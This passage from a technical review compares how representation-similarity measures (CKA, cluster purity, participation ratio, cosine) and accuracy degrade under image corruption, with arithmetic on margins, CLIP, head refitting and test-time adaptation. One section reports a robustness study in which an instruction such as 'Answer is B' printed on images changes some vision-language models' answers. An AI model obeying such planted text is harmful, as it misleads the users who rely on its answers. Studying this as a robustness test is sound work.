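The choice of threshold also favours pure clusters. With every image in its own cluster, the combined score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715. With all the images in one cluster, it is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. Merging two whole classes lowers the score by 0.07, as much as a drop of 0.23 in per-class purity. When classes start to overlap, a low threshold that leaves many images unattached will therefore often score best.

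Athreya and Rosen's main conclusion is that corruption breaks class clusters into fragments but does not mix the classes. Their scoring rule favors this result. In a separate experiment with salt-and-pepper noise, they diagrammed how clusters merge over several thresholds, and most classes merged into a single cluster early. Overlapping classes would produce both fragments at a low threshold and one large mixed cluster at a higher one.

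"Shatter" may also be the wrong word for what happens at the low threshold, where corruption seems to pull images away from their class's main cluster one by one more than it breaks the cluster into pieces. A per-class purity of 0.37 means that each class has about seven of its 20 images in its main cluster, or 74 images across all ten classes. If the ten main clusters are separate, the other 126 images have to fill the remaining 118 clusters, so nearly all of them are alone. The same calculation for clean images gives main clusters of about 17 images each, with about two dozen images outside them.

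Accuracy can hold up better than per-class purity because the head labels an image correctly whenever it is on the correct side of the head's boundaries, even if it has no close neighbour. At severity 5 the network labels about 137 of the 200 images correctly, but only 74 are in their class's main cluster, so at least 60 images get the right label while lying outside it.

### Per-class purity against accuracy

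Per-class purity follows accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.96 across the clean images and all 12 corrupted conditions. It falls by about 0.018 for each percentage point of accuracy lost. Relative to their clean values, per-class purity falls about twice as fast as accuracy. It lost a larger share of its clean value than accuracy did in 11 of the 12 conditions. The exception was the mildest fog, which hardly changed either measure.

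A correlation this high is less impressive than it sounds, because rising severity lowers both numbers and all 13 points come from one network. Athreya and Rosen suggest using per-class purity to indicate damage without measuring accuracy. But choosing the threshold and computing the score both require the true labels, and anyone who has those can simply measure accuracy.

Sampling error is large enough to obscure the smaller differences. With three draws of 200 images, an accuracy near 68% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Per-class purity for the same clean network was 0.87 in one of Athreya and Rosen's experiments and 0.85 in another, and one layer earlier it was 0.77 and 0.71. Over ten draws of clean images, the number of clusters at their first threshold ranged from 18 to 52. That number also rose with sample size, from 23 with 250 images to 464 with 2,000, while accuracy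 stayed at about 96%. When they drew unequal numbers of images per class, classes with five images or fewer had lower per-class purity than well-represented ones (0.77 against 0.91 in one setting), again with accuracy near 96%.

A gap of 0.05 between two rows of the table could therefore be sampling error, but the fall from 0.87 to 0.37 is far too large for that.

Athreya and Rosen also tested a ResNet-50, using noise they generated themselves. It was much more fragile than the transformer.

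| Noise | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Gaussian | 91.5% | 63.0% |
| Salt-and-pepper, 10% of pixels | 62.0% | 10.0% |
| Poisson (shot) | 89.5% | 10.0% |

A network that gives every image the same label has an accuracy of 10.0% when each class has the same number of images. Under salt-and-pepper noise, the class clusters in the ResNet's last convolutional stage almost completely disappeared. Under Gaussian noise, some class groups were still visible. Structure and accuracy fell together here, but the comparison uses diagrams without purity scores, so it cannot show which fell faster.

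These figures should not be combined with the CIFAR-10-C ones. The transformer's accuracy was 91.5% with Athreya and Rosen's own Gaussian noise but 68.3% with CIFAR-10-C's at severity 5, although both have a nominal standard deviation of 0.1. The gap may be due to when the noise is added. CIFAR images are enlarged to seven times their width before they enter this transformer. Enlargement turns noise already in the image into blotches seven pixels wide, while noise added afterward differs from pixel to pixel and partly averages out within a patch.

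### CKA on satellite and aerial images

A study of satellite and aerial images suggests the opposite. Lehmann and colleagues trained a linear head on clean images for each of their 16 frozen networks, using four datasets with 10 to 45 classes. They then tested the networks and heads, unchanged, on images with simulated clouds and cloud shadows, sensor noise, or motion blur from a moving satellite. Average accuracy across networks and datasets fell much further than on CIFAR-10-C.

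| Corruption | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Average accuracy at severity 5 is 23%, which is 28% of the clean accuracy. Guessing would get about 7% on these datasets, and subtracting that from both accuracies lowers the retained share to 21%.

CKA held up better than accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues measured it between clean and corrupted images at the layer that feeds the head. Averaged over the three corruptions, CKA fell from 0.93 at severity 1 to 0.71 at severity 5 in networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.83 to 0.40 in networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Zero is a reasonable floor because they used a debiased version of CKA. Retention at severity 5 is then 71% in the first group and 40% in the second, both well above the retention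 of accuracy.

Averaged over all corruptions and severities, the first group was slightly less accurate. It should have been much more accurate if CKA measured the structure that classification depends on.

The starkest case is Clay, a network pretrained on satellite images. Under the heaviest cloud, its CKA stayed above 0.8, but its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 0.73. Nearly every network in the study was overconfident. If Clay was too, it labelled at most 27% of these images correctly, since confidence cannot exceed 1, compared with 85% of clean images.

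The heaviest simulated cloud covers the whole picture, so part of this loss of accuracy comes from ground that is hard or impossible to see. This makes the high CKA more informative, because whatever preserved the arrangement of the images was largely not what distinguishes their classes.

A likely explanation is the low effective dimension of the satellite group's representations. On clean images, their participation ratio averaged about 13, compared with 31 for the other group, so their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. CKA gives high-variance directions far more weight than low-variance ones. A few high-variance directions that respond to, say, overall colour or terrain could therefore keep CKA high even when the low-variance directions that separate the classes are lost. Lehmann and colleagues propose instead that pretraining on satellite images rewards features that change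 little when an image is degraded. Both explanations could be true, and neither has been tested by changing the pretraining while keeping the architecture fixed.

Lehmann and colleagues ranked 15 networks by CKA and by how much their calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) worsened under corruption. The two rankings were positively correlated in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, with a median correlation of 0.39. Networks whose representations moved least tended to become the most overconfident. Panopticon was an exception, with a high CKA (0.79) but the fewest confident mistakes on images whose representations had moved far.

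The study's design includes cosine similarity and participation ratio at four depths in each network. But for corrupted images it reports CKA only at the head's input, and it reports participation ratio only for clean images. These results cannot show whether structure and accuracy diverge early in the network or at the end.

Like CKA, cosine similarity can make representations look well preserved even when accuracy has dropped sharply. In the concept models built on CLIP, it was still 0.72 at corruption severity 5, while accuracy had fallen from 70% to 27%.

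### Effective dimension and noise in the last layer

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reports a correlation of −0.94 between the change in effective dimension and the change in accuracy under noise. Effective dimension here is the participation ratio of the last representation before the head. Yadav presents the result as evidence that damaged geometry causes accuracy loss.

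Yadav adds noise directly to the last representation of networks trained on CIFAR-10, not to the images. Unlike pixel noise, independent noise added at this point causes no consistent shift in the activations and spreads evenly over all the features. The experiment therefore tests how much random noise a classification head can tolerate, and provides little evidence about how a noisy photograph affects the network.

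The correlation also rests on only 21 points, from three networks at different noise levels. The figures below are for the strongest noise.

| Network | Effective dimension, clean → noisy | Accuracy, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9.8 → 229 | 86.8% → 85.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 9.2 → 226 | 85.9% → 84.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.0 → 676 | 88.4% → 12.7% |

Most of the correlation comes from DenseNet-121, which accounts for nearly all the variation in accuracy. Yadav attributes the model's collapse to its dense connections between layers, which could spread a small disturbance through the network. But noise added to the last representation enters after those connections, so they can hardly be the reason. The correlation is just as strong within ResNet-18, but it is based on five noise levels across which accuracy falls by about one point.

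The two ResNets are the more instructive cases, because their effective dimension grew more than twentyfold while accuracy barely moved. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose ten of a layer's 512 directions each carry a variance of 1 and the others carry none. The participation ratio is 10. Now add independent noise with a variance of 0.1 in every direction:

PR = (10 × 1.1 + 502 × 0.1)² / (10 × 1.1² + 502 × 0.1²) = 61.2² / 17.12 ≈ 219

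The ratio jumps to about the value Yadav measured in ResNet-18. Yet in each of the ten directions that matter, the noise has only a tenth of the signal's variance, which a head can easily tolerate. Most of the increase comes from the other 502 directions, and the head can give those little weight.

Yadav's second experiment supports this account. Keeping only the nine strongest directions of ResNet-18's last representation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points, while keeping only eight lowered it by about three points. Ten classes need at most nine directions to be equally far apart, so we would expect a count of nine if the class clusters supplied nearly all the useful variance.

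The relationship between effective dimension and accuracy also changes sign. Across 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers on clean images, Yadav finds that a higher effective dimension in the last layer goes with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.50). Under added noise, a higher effective dimension goes with lower accuracy. A rise can reflect richer class information or more noise, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

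### MRI and chest X-ray networks

In medical networks, too, whether structure appears to survive corruption depends on the measure, though the evidence is harder to compare with accuracy. Mielcarz and colleagues found that CKA fell on MRI scans while RankMe stayed nearly constant. This is roughly the reverse of Yadav's ResNets, whose effective dimension changed enormously while their predictions did not.

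Mielcarz and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of their five networks. As a reference, they ran the same scans through TumorSynth, a separate program that outlines brain tissue and tumours, and measured the overlap between its outlines for the clean and corrupted versions of each scan on a scale from 0 to 1. Ghosting, which adds displaced copies of the anatomy, lowered the overlap most, from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the harshest.

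The five networks' representations did not follow the same order. Ghosting changed them strongly in BrainFM and BrainIAC but very little in the other three networks. Artificial spikes in the scanner's frequency data, which put stripes across the picture, changed the representations substantially in every network except 3DINO but harmed the outlines only moderately. This mismatch shows that an artifact's harm in one network is a poor guide to its harm in another. It doesn't prove that CKA fails to track a network's own predictions, because TumorSynth doesn't use any of these representations.

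Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, tested four frozen chest X-ray networks, each with a small trainable network and a linear classifier on top. They measured the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted representations, and the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with a disease above one without it (0.5 is guessing). The cosine similarity fell as low as 0.33, and the AUROC fell by up to 0.12. The largest fall in AUROC came from an adversarial attack, so these two figures can't be compared as effects of the same common corruption.

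Mansur and colleagues tried to repair the small network by retraining it on clean and altered images, with a loss term that rewards a high cosine between the two versions of each image. The cosine rose above 0.97 in nearly every case, and the AUROC on altered images improved for most of the networks but not all. A high cosine is not independent evidence of robustness when a network has been trained to produce it, because a network that gave every image the same output would reach a cosine of 1 without being able to tell classes apart.

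### The results side by side

Whether structure outlasts accuracy depends mainly on what counts as structure. CKA fell more slowly than accuracy on satellite images, probably because much of what it measured had little to do with the classes. Per-class purity, which is defined by class membership, fell faster than accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. It is also a stricter criterion than correct classification by the head, because it requires an image to have close neighbours of its own class. None of these studies applied CKA and a cluster score to the same network, so part of the contrast could come from differences between the networks, images and corruptions.

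The table gives each quantity as a share of its value on clean images, without subtracting a floor. The accuracy for Lehmann and colleagues is the average over all their networks, because the two groups of networks differed little.

| Study and condition | Measure of structure | Structure kept | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athreya and Rosen, Gaussian noise, severity 5 | Global purity | 99% | 71% |
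| Athreya and Rosen, Gaussian noise, severity 5 | Per-class purity | 43% | 71% |
| Athreya and Rosen, motion blur, severity 5 | Per-class purity | 60% | 85% |
| Athreya and Rosen, fog, severity 5 | Per-class purity | 61% | 79% |
| Athreya and Rosen, JPEG compression, severity 5 | Per-class purity | 64% | 84% |
| Lehmann and colleagues, pretrained on satellite or aerial images, severity 5 | CKA | 71% | 28% |
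| Lehmann and colleagues, pretrained on ordinary photographs, severity 5 | CKA | 40% | 28% |
| Yadav, ResNet-18, noise in the last layer | Participation ratio | 23 times the clean value | 98% |
| Yadav, DenseNet-121, noise in the last layer | Participation ratio | 68 times the clean value | 14% |

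## How geometry can survive while predictions fail

A label changes only when corruption carries an image's representation across one of the head's boundaries. If the network assigns the clean image to class c, the distance from its representation to the boundary with a rival class k is

m_k = (score_c − score_k) / |w_c − w_k|

where w_c and w_k are the two classes' weights in the head. If corruption displaces the representation by δ, the label stays the same as long as, for every rival k,

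−δ · (w_c − w_k) / |w_c − w_k| < m_k

The left side is how far the representation moves straight towards the boundary. The smallest m_k is the image's margin. Movement parallel to a boundary, or away from it, cannot take the representation across that boundary. CKA does not use the head's weights, so it cannot distinguish such movement from movement towards the boundary.

### A shift shared by every image

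Suppose a layer has one feature. Every frog is at −1, every truck is at +1, and the head's boundary is at 0. A corruption adds 3 to every representation, which puts the frogs at 2 and the trucks at 4. The head now labels everything a truck. With equal numbers of each, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing.

CKA stays at 1 because it subtracts each set's mean first, which leaves both sets at −1 and +1. The distances between images don't change, so neither do their neighbours or clusters. Structure retention is therefore 100%, while accuracy retention is 0%. A refitted head could put its boundary at 3 and classify every image correctly. Of the common measures, only the cosine between clean and corrupted versions would show the damage. Its average falls from 1 to 0 because the frogs' values have changed sign.

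Whether a shift changes labels depends on its direction as well as its size. A shift of 0.9 would have changed no labels. In a layer with 512 features, a shift of length 3 in a random direction typically moves the images only 3/√512, or 0.13, along the line between the two classes, which would also change no labels here. The shift that pixel noise causes through the ReLUs varies in size between images, so in practice CKA would drop somewhat below 1.

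CLIP adds a complication, because it rescales every image's representation to length 1. Suppose the frogs and trucks start at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the shift of 3 is at right angles to the line between them. They move to (−1, 3) and (1, 3), and rescaling brings them to about (−0.32, 0.95) and (0.32, 0.95). The distance between the classes has shrunk from 2 to 0.63. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, derive the general rule for two classes in a simplified model of CLIP. The variance between the class means is

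V = |μ|² / (|μ|² + d_irr + s²|δ|² + s²d_noise)

Here μ is the class signal, d_irr is the number of features unrelated to the class, s is the severity, δ is the shared shift at severity 1, and d_noise is the number of features that carry random noise. In the example, V falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

CKA is still 1 after this contraction, because it is unaffected by a common change of scale. The predicted labels don't change either, because multiplying a representation by a positive number preserves the order of CLIP's class scores. Yet across the clean images of CIFAR-100 and 75 corrupted versions of them, Bao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between V and CLIP's accuracy. The contraction itself cannot have caused the errors. The correlation probably arises because V falls as the shift and the noise grow relative to the class signal, and these do push images across class boundaries.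 Total variance, which needs no labels, had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy, so a general contraction that accompanies rising severity accounts for much of the relationship.

### Small margins in CLIP

In the concept models built on CLIP, the average cosine between clean and corrupted representations was still 0.72 at severity 5. For two vectors of length 1, that cosine means a displacement of

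√(2 − 2 × 0.72) ≈ 0.75

If the displacement pointed in a random direction, its squared length would be spread evenly over CLIP's 512 dimensions, so its typical projection on any one direction would be 0.75/√512, or about 0.033.

A difference that small can matter because CLIP's scores for different classes are close together. CLIP compares an image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and picks the text with the highest cosine similarity to the image. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that on CIFAR-100 classes the average cosine was 0.26 between an image and its correct text and 0.20 over all image-text pairs. The median gap between the correct class and its highest-scoring rival was only 0.005, including images that CLIP gets wrong, for which the gap is negative. On Flowers102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes,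 *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean gap of 0.018 between the top two classes.

We turn these gaps into margins by dividing them by the distance between the two class vectors. Liu and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.85 between the text vectors of easily confused flowers, so those vectors are √(2 − 2 × 0.85), or about 0.55, apart.

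| | CIFAR-100 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leading scores | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Margin, if the class vectors are 0.55 apart | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Typical random movement towards one boundary, or away from it | 0.033 | 0.033 |

A random displacement would carry an image across that boundary about one time in six if its margin were 0.033, and about two times in five if its margin were 0.009. Each additional close rival class adds another boundary that the image could cross. These figures are rough because the cosine of 0.72 comes from ImageNet and a version of CLIP with smaller patches, and because real corruptions don't displace images at random. Still, they show that a cosine of 0.72 is compatible with widespread errors.

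Small gaps in cosine also make a large difference to CLIP's confidence. According to *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), CLIP multiplies each cosine by 100 before converting it to a probability. A gap of 0.005 between two classes therefore gives odds of 1.6 to 1, while a gap of 0.018 gives odds of 6 to 1.

Liu and colleagues prove that a class keeps its lead over a rival if the whole displacement, in any direction, is shorter than the distance to the boundary between them. A displacement of 0.75 is more than twenty times a margin of 0.033, so the guarantee does not apply. They also searched for displacements that changed the predicted class and found an average length of 0.23. This is longer than 0.033, perhaps because the search did not take the shortest route, but less than a third of 0.75.

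The margin depends on the class vectors as well as the image. Liu and colleagues kept the same image network but replaced each flower's text vector with the average representation of two labelled photographs. The mean gap rose from 0.018 to 0.028, the average switching distance from 0.23 to 0.98, and accuracy from 61% to 77%.

### Class information in weak directions

A corruption can also destroy class information that accounts for little of the variance. Suppose ten directions that follow the background have a variance of 1 each, and the nine directions that separate ten classes have a variance of 0.1 each. The class directions then hold 0.9 of 10.9 units of variance, or 8%. If a corruption erases them and changes nothing else, CKA is the square root of the share of squared variance that remains:

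CKA = √(10 / (10 + 9 × 0.1²)) = √(10 / 10.09) ≈ 0.996

Accuracy falls to 10%. Unlike the shared shift, this damage is permanent, and no refitted head could undo it.

CKA barely reflects the loss because it weights each direction by the square of its variance, so each class direction here counts a hundredth as much as a background direction. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that a related measure, normalised Bures similarity, depends only linearly on variance.

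Deletion experiments show the same insensitivity in trained networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes deleting directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the weakest. CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the directions were gone. By then a probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, on a task where guessing gets 50%. The Procrustes distance detected the change when about 85% of the directions were gone and accuracy was 70%.

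*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats the test on image classifiers, ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. It counts a deletion as detectable if the score changes more than it does when the network is retrained from a different random start. For CKA, this took deleting 99% of the directions, averaged over the first and last layers. If that figure holds for the last layer alone, about five of its 512 directions would be left, fewer than the nine that ten equally separated classes need. This standard is demanding, though, because CKA may fall noticeably before the change exceeds the difference between two separately trained networks.

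Corruptions rarely remove only the weakest directions, and in a classifier's last layer, differences between classes usually account for most of the variance. The loss of weak directions is a more plausible explanation for failed predictions with intact geometry in general-purpose networks such as CLIP, or in the satellite networks whose CKA stayed high while their accuracy collapsed.

### Gradual movement and sudden errors

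Accuracy changes only when representations cross a decision boundary, so it can stay level while they move towards the boundary, then fall abruptly when many of them cross. Suppose a corruption pushes the representation of every frog image 0.25 closer to the boundary at each severity level. In network A, the frogs' margins, or starting distances from the boundary, are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2. In network B, they are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The average margin is 1 in both networks.

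| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Frogs labelled correctly, network A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Frogs labelled correctly, network B | 88% | 75% | 63% | 50% | 38% |

The frog representations move identically in both networks, yet accuracy collapses between severities 3 and 5 in network A and declines steadily in the other. At severity 3, structure would seem to decay faster than accuracy in network A because no frog representation has reached the decision boundary yet.

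Real networks probably lie between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues report cosine similarity and accuracy for DCBM, the concept model that uses image crops, under Gaussian noise on ImageNet.

| Severity | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the clean representation | 1 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 54% | 45% | 30% | 15% | 5% |

Accuracy falls by 16 points as cosine similarity drops by the first 0.14, and by another 24 points as it drops by the next 0.11. Accuracy falls faster after the first step but doesn't collapse suddenly, as one would expect if margins vary widely between images.

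### Large movements with the same answer

Representations can also move a long way without changing the output. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They asked multiple-choice questions about pictures and altered the pictures, for example by shifting them sideways by up to 16 pixels, rotating them 30 degrees, or printing an instruction such as "Answer is B" on them. They then measured how far each change moved the last layer's representations. The table gives this drift as a share of the average distance between unrelated images.

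| Change to the picture | Qwen3-VL-2B, answers changed | Qwen3-VL-2B, drift | Gemma-3-4B, answers changed | Gemma-3-4B, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 6% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Rotation | 12% | 9% | 17% | 20% |
| Printed instruction | 19% | 78% | 20% | 18% |

In Qwen3-VL-2B, the printed instruction moved the representations almost nine times as far as rotation did, but it changed only about one and a half times as many answers. Gemma-3-4B's answers changed about as often, though its representations moved less than a quarter as far.

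The drift figures are averages over all images, including those whose answer changed. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the answer stayed the same in 81% of cases. If the representations in those cases had not moved, the other 19% would have had to move about four times as far as the average distance between unrelated images. Most of the representations must therefore have moved even where the answer stayed the same, unless a few extreme cases skew the averages.

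A more serious problem is that the two columns come from different procedures. Wani and colleagues counted changed answers by scoring the listed options, but they measured this drift on the model's freely written answers, so some of it may reflect a change of wording. In Qwen3-VL-2B, with the options listed, the cosine with the original at the last position before the answer was 0.92 for the printed instruction and 0.98 for rotation. The printed instruction caused much less drift here than in the freely written answers, though still the most of any change they tested.

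A printed instruction also differs from common corruptions because the model can read and follow it. In a separate check on 100 images, Wani and colleagues found that blur changed 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, JPEG compression 7.4% and Gaussian noise 2.9%, but they did not report drift for these corruptions. When they added increasing noise to two example images, the chosen answer's lead over its closest alternative shrank steadily, even while the answer stayed the same.

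### Equal similarity, unequal accuracy

Converting a rate of structural decay into a rate of accuracy loss requires knowing the margins and the direction each image moves. A similarity score measures neither, and accuracy counts only the images on the correct side of the boundary. For example, if every image moved directly away from its nearest boundary, accuracy could stay the same however far the images moved.

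Zhang and colleagues' results show that cosine similarity and accuracy are only loosely linked, even within one frozen CLIP network. Three corruptions of ImageNet produced the same average cosine similarity, 0.75, but different accuracies.

| Corruption | Cosine | DCBM accuracy | Label-free CBM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, severity 5 | 0.75 | 28% | 36% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 0.75 | 30% | 40% |
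| Small scattered obstructions, severity 5 | 0.75 | 38% | 48% |

Both models receive the same CLIP representations, so the 8-to-10-point gap between the last two columns comes entirely from how each model uses them. The gap is already about six points on clean images. Accuracy doesn't determine the cosine either. Fog and severity-4 salt-and-pepper noise both left DCBM with 28% accuracy, but the cosine was 0.75 for fog and 0.70 for the noise.

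Even an apparent improvement in geometry can make predictions worse. CLIP represents images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, and several methods try to bring them closer together. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) points out that the average distance between them can shrink while the ranking of the class scores gets worse, which lowers accuracy.

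## What refitting recovers from corrupted features

CKA can stay close to 1 both when corruption shifts every image's features in the same way and when it removes the directions that separate the classes. Refitting the head distinguishes the two cases, because a new head can correct for the shift but cannot restore the lost directions.

### Splitting the accuracy loss

The test needs three accuracies from one network. Two come from the deployed head, meaning the original one trained on clean images, which researchers test on clean and on corrupted images. The third comes from a refitted head, tested on corrupted images that it did not see in training. The accuracy loss then splits into two parts:

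clean − deployed = (refitted − deployed) + (clean − refitted)

The first bracket is the loss that occurs because the deployed head's boundaries are in the wrong place, even though the layer still has usable class information. The second is the loss that a new linear head cannot repair.

That second part has several possible causes. The corruption may have destroyed information in the pixels, or the layers may have discarded information that the pixels still held. The layer may also hold the information in a form that no linear head can use. Comparison with a whole network retrained on images with the same corruption helps to separate these causes. The accuracies below are invented to show the arithmetic.

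| Network and images | Accuracy | Drop from the row above | Likely cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, clean images | 90% | | |
| Retrained network, corrupted images | 82% | 8 points | Information missing from the pixels |
| Refitted head, corrupted images | 70% | 12 points | Information that the frozen layers discarded or tangled |
| Deployed head, corrupted images | 50% | 20 points | Misreading |

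No layer can hold more information about the label than the corrupted image does, because the layer computes its representation from that image and from weights that are the same for every image. Any classifier that works on the representation therefore also works on the image, by running the layers first. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x′)

Here y is the label, z the representation, x′ the corrupted image, and I the mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The same rule applies from each layer to the next. Linear probes can still be more accurate at later layers, because those layers rearrange the information so that a flat boundary can separate the classes.

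A better network might extract more from the same pixels than the retrained network does. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) compared people with three networks on ten breeds of dog. People were more accurate on noisy and blurred pictures, even after the researchers had fine-tuned the networks on the same distortion. The 8 points in the table are therefore an upper estimate of what the pixels lost. The reference network also has to be trained on the corruption being tested. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a VGG-16 fine-tuned on noise did well on noisy images and poorly on blurred ones, and one fine-tuned on blur did the reverse.

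A head refitted on a few thousand images may be worse than the original even when the features are intact, so a careful experiment also refits a head on the same number of clean images. A head refitted to Gaussian noise alone doesn't have to classify foggy images, so it may do better on noise than any single head that has to handle every corruption. Zhang and colleagues retrained heads on stable concepts using only clean images, so their results don't measure misreading in this sense.

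### One answer for almost every noisy image

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested five people and three networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) on pictures from 16 categories. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The researchers then added random noise and increased its width, which sets how far a pixel's value can move. At a width of 0.1, people's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%, while VGG-16's fell from 89.9% to 44.0% and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%.

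The networks' mistakes were far from random. At a width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and GoogLeNet did so for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. The favoured category changed with the network and the type of distortion, and it didn't simply reflect how common each category was in the training images. (Some later methods use the spread of predictions over classes to estimate accuracy without labels.)

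The pictures still contained enough information to do better than AlexNet did. People named about 46% of them correctly at that noise level. AlexNet answered "bottle" 92% of the time, but only one picture in 16 showed a bottle, so it can have been right on at most 14%.

Noise may have shifted all the representations together into the region that the head labels "bottle", or it may have made them nearly identical, in which case no new head could help. Geirhos and colleagues did not refit the heads, so their result fits either explanation. They suggest that the networks treat noise as part of the object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the picture.

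### Replacing the stored means and variances

If much of the damage is a shared shift, we should be able to remove some of it without labels. Batch normalisation, which most convolutional networks use, offers a simple way to do this. It standardises each channel with a mean and variance stored during training. Suppose a channel's stored mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.2. If noise raises the channel's mean to 0.7, an average noisy image gets a standardised value of (0.7 − 0.5)/0.2 = 1. The next layer receives a value that, on clean images, would indicate a stronger response than usual.

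Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored values with a mixture of the training statistics and statistics from n corrupted test images:

μ = N/(N + n) × μ_train + n/(N + n) × μ_test

σ² = N/(N + n) × σ²_train + n/(N + n) × σ²_test

N is the number of images that the training statistics count for. With N = 0, the network uses only the test images' statistics, and with a very large N, it behaves as it did before the correction. With N = 16 and eight test images, the training statistics get two-thirds of the weight. The correction needs no labels and leaves every learned weight unchanged.

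Using all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity, the correction reduced ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. With eight images the mCE was 65.0, and with one it was 71.4. The training statistics stabilise the correction when the sample is small. Without them (N = 0), it took about eight images to do better than no correction.

The correction lowered the mCE of all 25 convolutional networks that Schneider and colleagues took from a standard software library, often by about 10 points. It also helped networks whose training had already made them more robust, such as a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, whose mCE fell from 65.3 to 51.0.

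In Schneider and colleagues' tests, correcting the mean and variance of every channel closes 11.5 points of a ResNet-50's 36.9-point robustness gap, or 31%. The model's clean accuracy is 76.1%. They conclude that shifts in the mean and variance of features can explain most of the performance loss on corrupted images, but their figures support a weaker claim, since most of the gap remains after the correction.

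To see where the shifts occur, they measured a distance between the clean and corrupted statistics of each channel:

distance² = (μ_test − μ_train)² / σ²_train + (σ_test/σ_train − 1)²

The distance was largest in the early and late parts of ResNet-50, at the layers that reduce its resolution. Across corruptions, the distance correlated with error both before and after the correction. It therefore also correlates with damage that new means and variances cannot repair.

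In a ResNet, batch normalisation comes before the ReLU, so correcting it in early layers can preserve information that the uncorrected network would have discarded. The 11.5-point gain shows that the corrupted images still contained that information, but it may have been missing from the uncorrected last layer. The gain therefore doesn't measure how much of the accuracy loss came from misreading the features in that layer.

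Training on far more images can make the correction unnecessary. The correction lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same design was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its mCE started at 51.7 and fell by only 0.1. A larger version got slightly worse, going from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues suggest that large-scale training had already removed the shift in mean and variance.

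The method also assumes that the images in a batch share a corruption. On a shuffled mix of all ImageNet-C corruptions and severities, it barely changed ResNet-50's error, from 61.1% to 60.9%, because a mean computed over foggy, noisy and blurred images is wrong for each of them.

### Test-time adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Batch-normalisation correction is the simplest form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network using unlabelled test images. Many methods also train some of the weights. TENT, a common baseline, adjusts the scale and offset of each normalised channel to make the network's predictions more confident.

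Refitting still works less well on small batches because their statistics are noisy. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested batches of 32, 128 and 512 images on CIFAR-10-C. The accuracy of plain batch-normalisation correction rose with batch size in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity. TENT's accuracy did so in only five and peaked at 128 in the other seven. Larger batches give TENT better statistics but also fewer training steps for the same number of images. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) recommends batches of at least 16 to 32 for its own method.

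Networks that match images with text have the same problem. *CAMA* (2026), a method for them, uses shrinkage to stabilise its estimates from each batch, much as N does in the formula above. With batches of four, shrinkage raised accuracy by 7.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, 21.0 on CIFAR-100-C (the version with 100 classes) and 11.2 on ImageNet-C. It also made the results on CIFAR-10-C vary less between random seeds, reducing the standard deviation from 4.1 points to 0.2.

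Mixed corruptions also remain a problem. *Ramen* (2026) reports that most existing methods lose noticeable accuracy when a test stream mixes several kinds of image, even when the learning rate is tuned for that setting. In *MixTTA* (2026), a competing method that aligns features with a fixed target gained little when a batch contained several corruptions.

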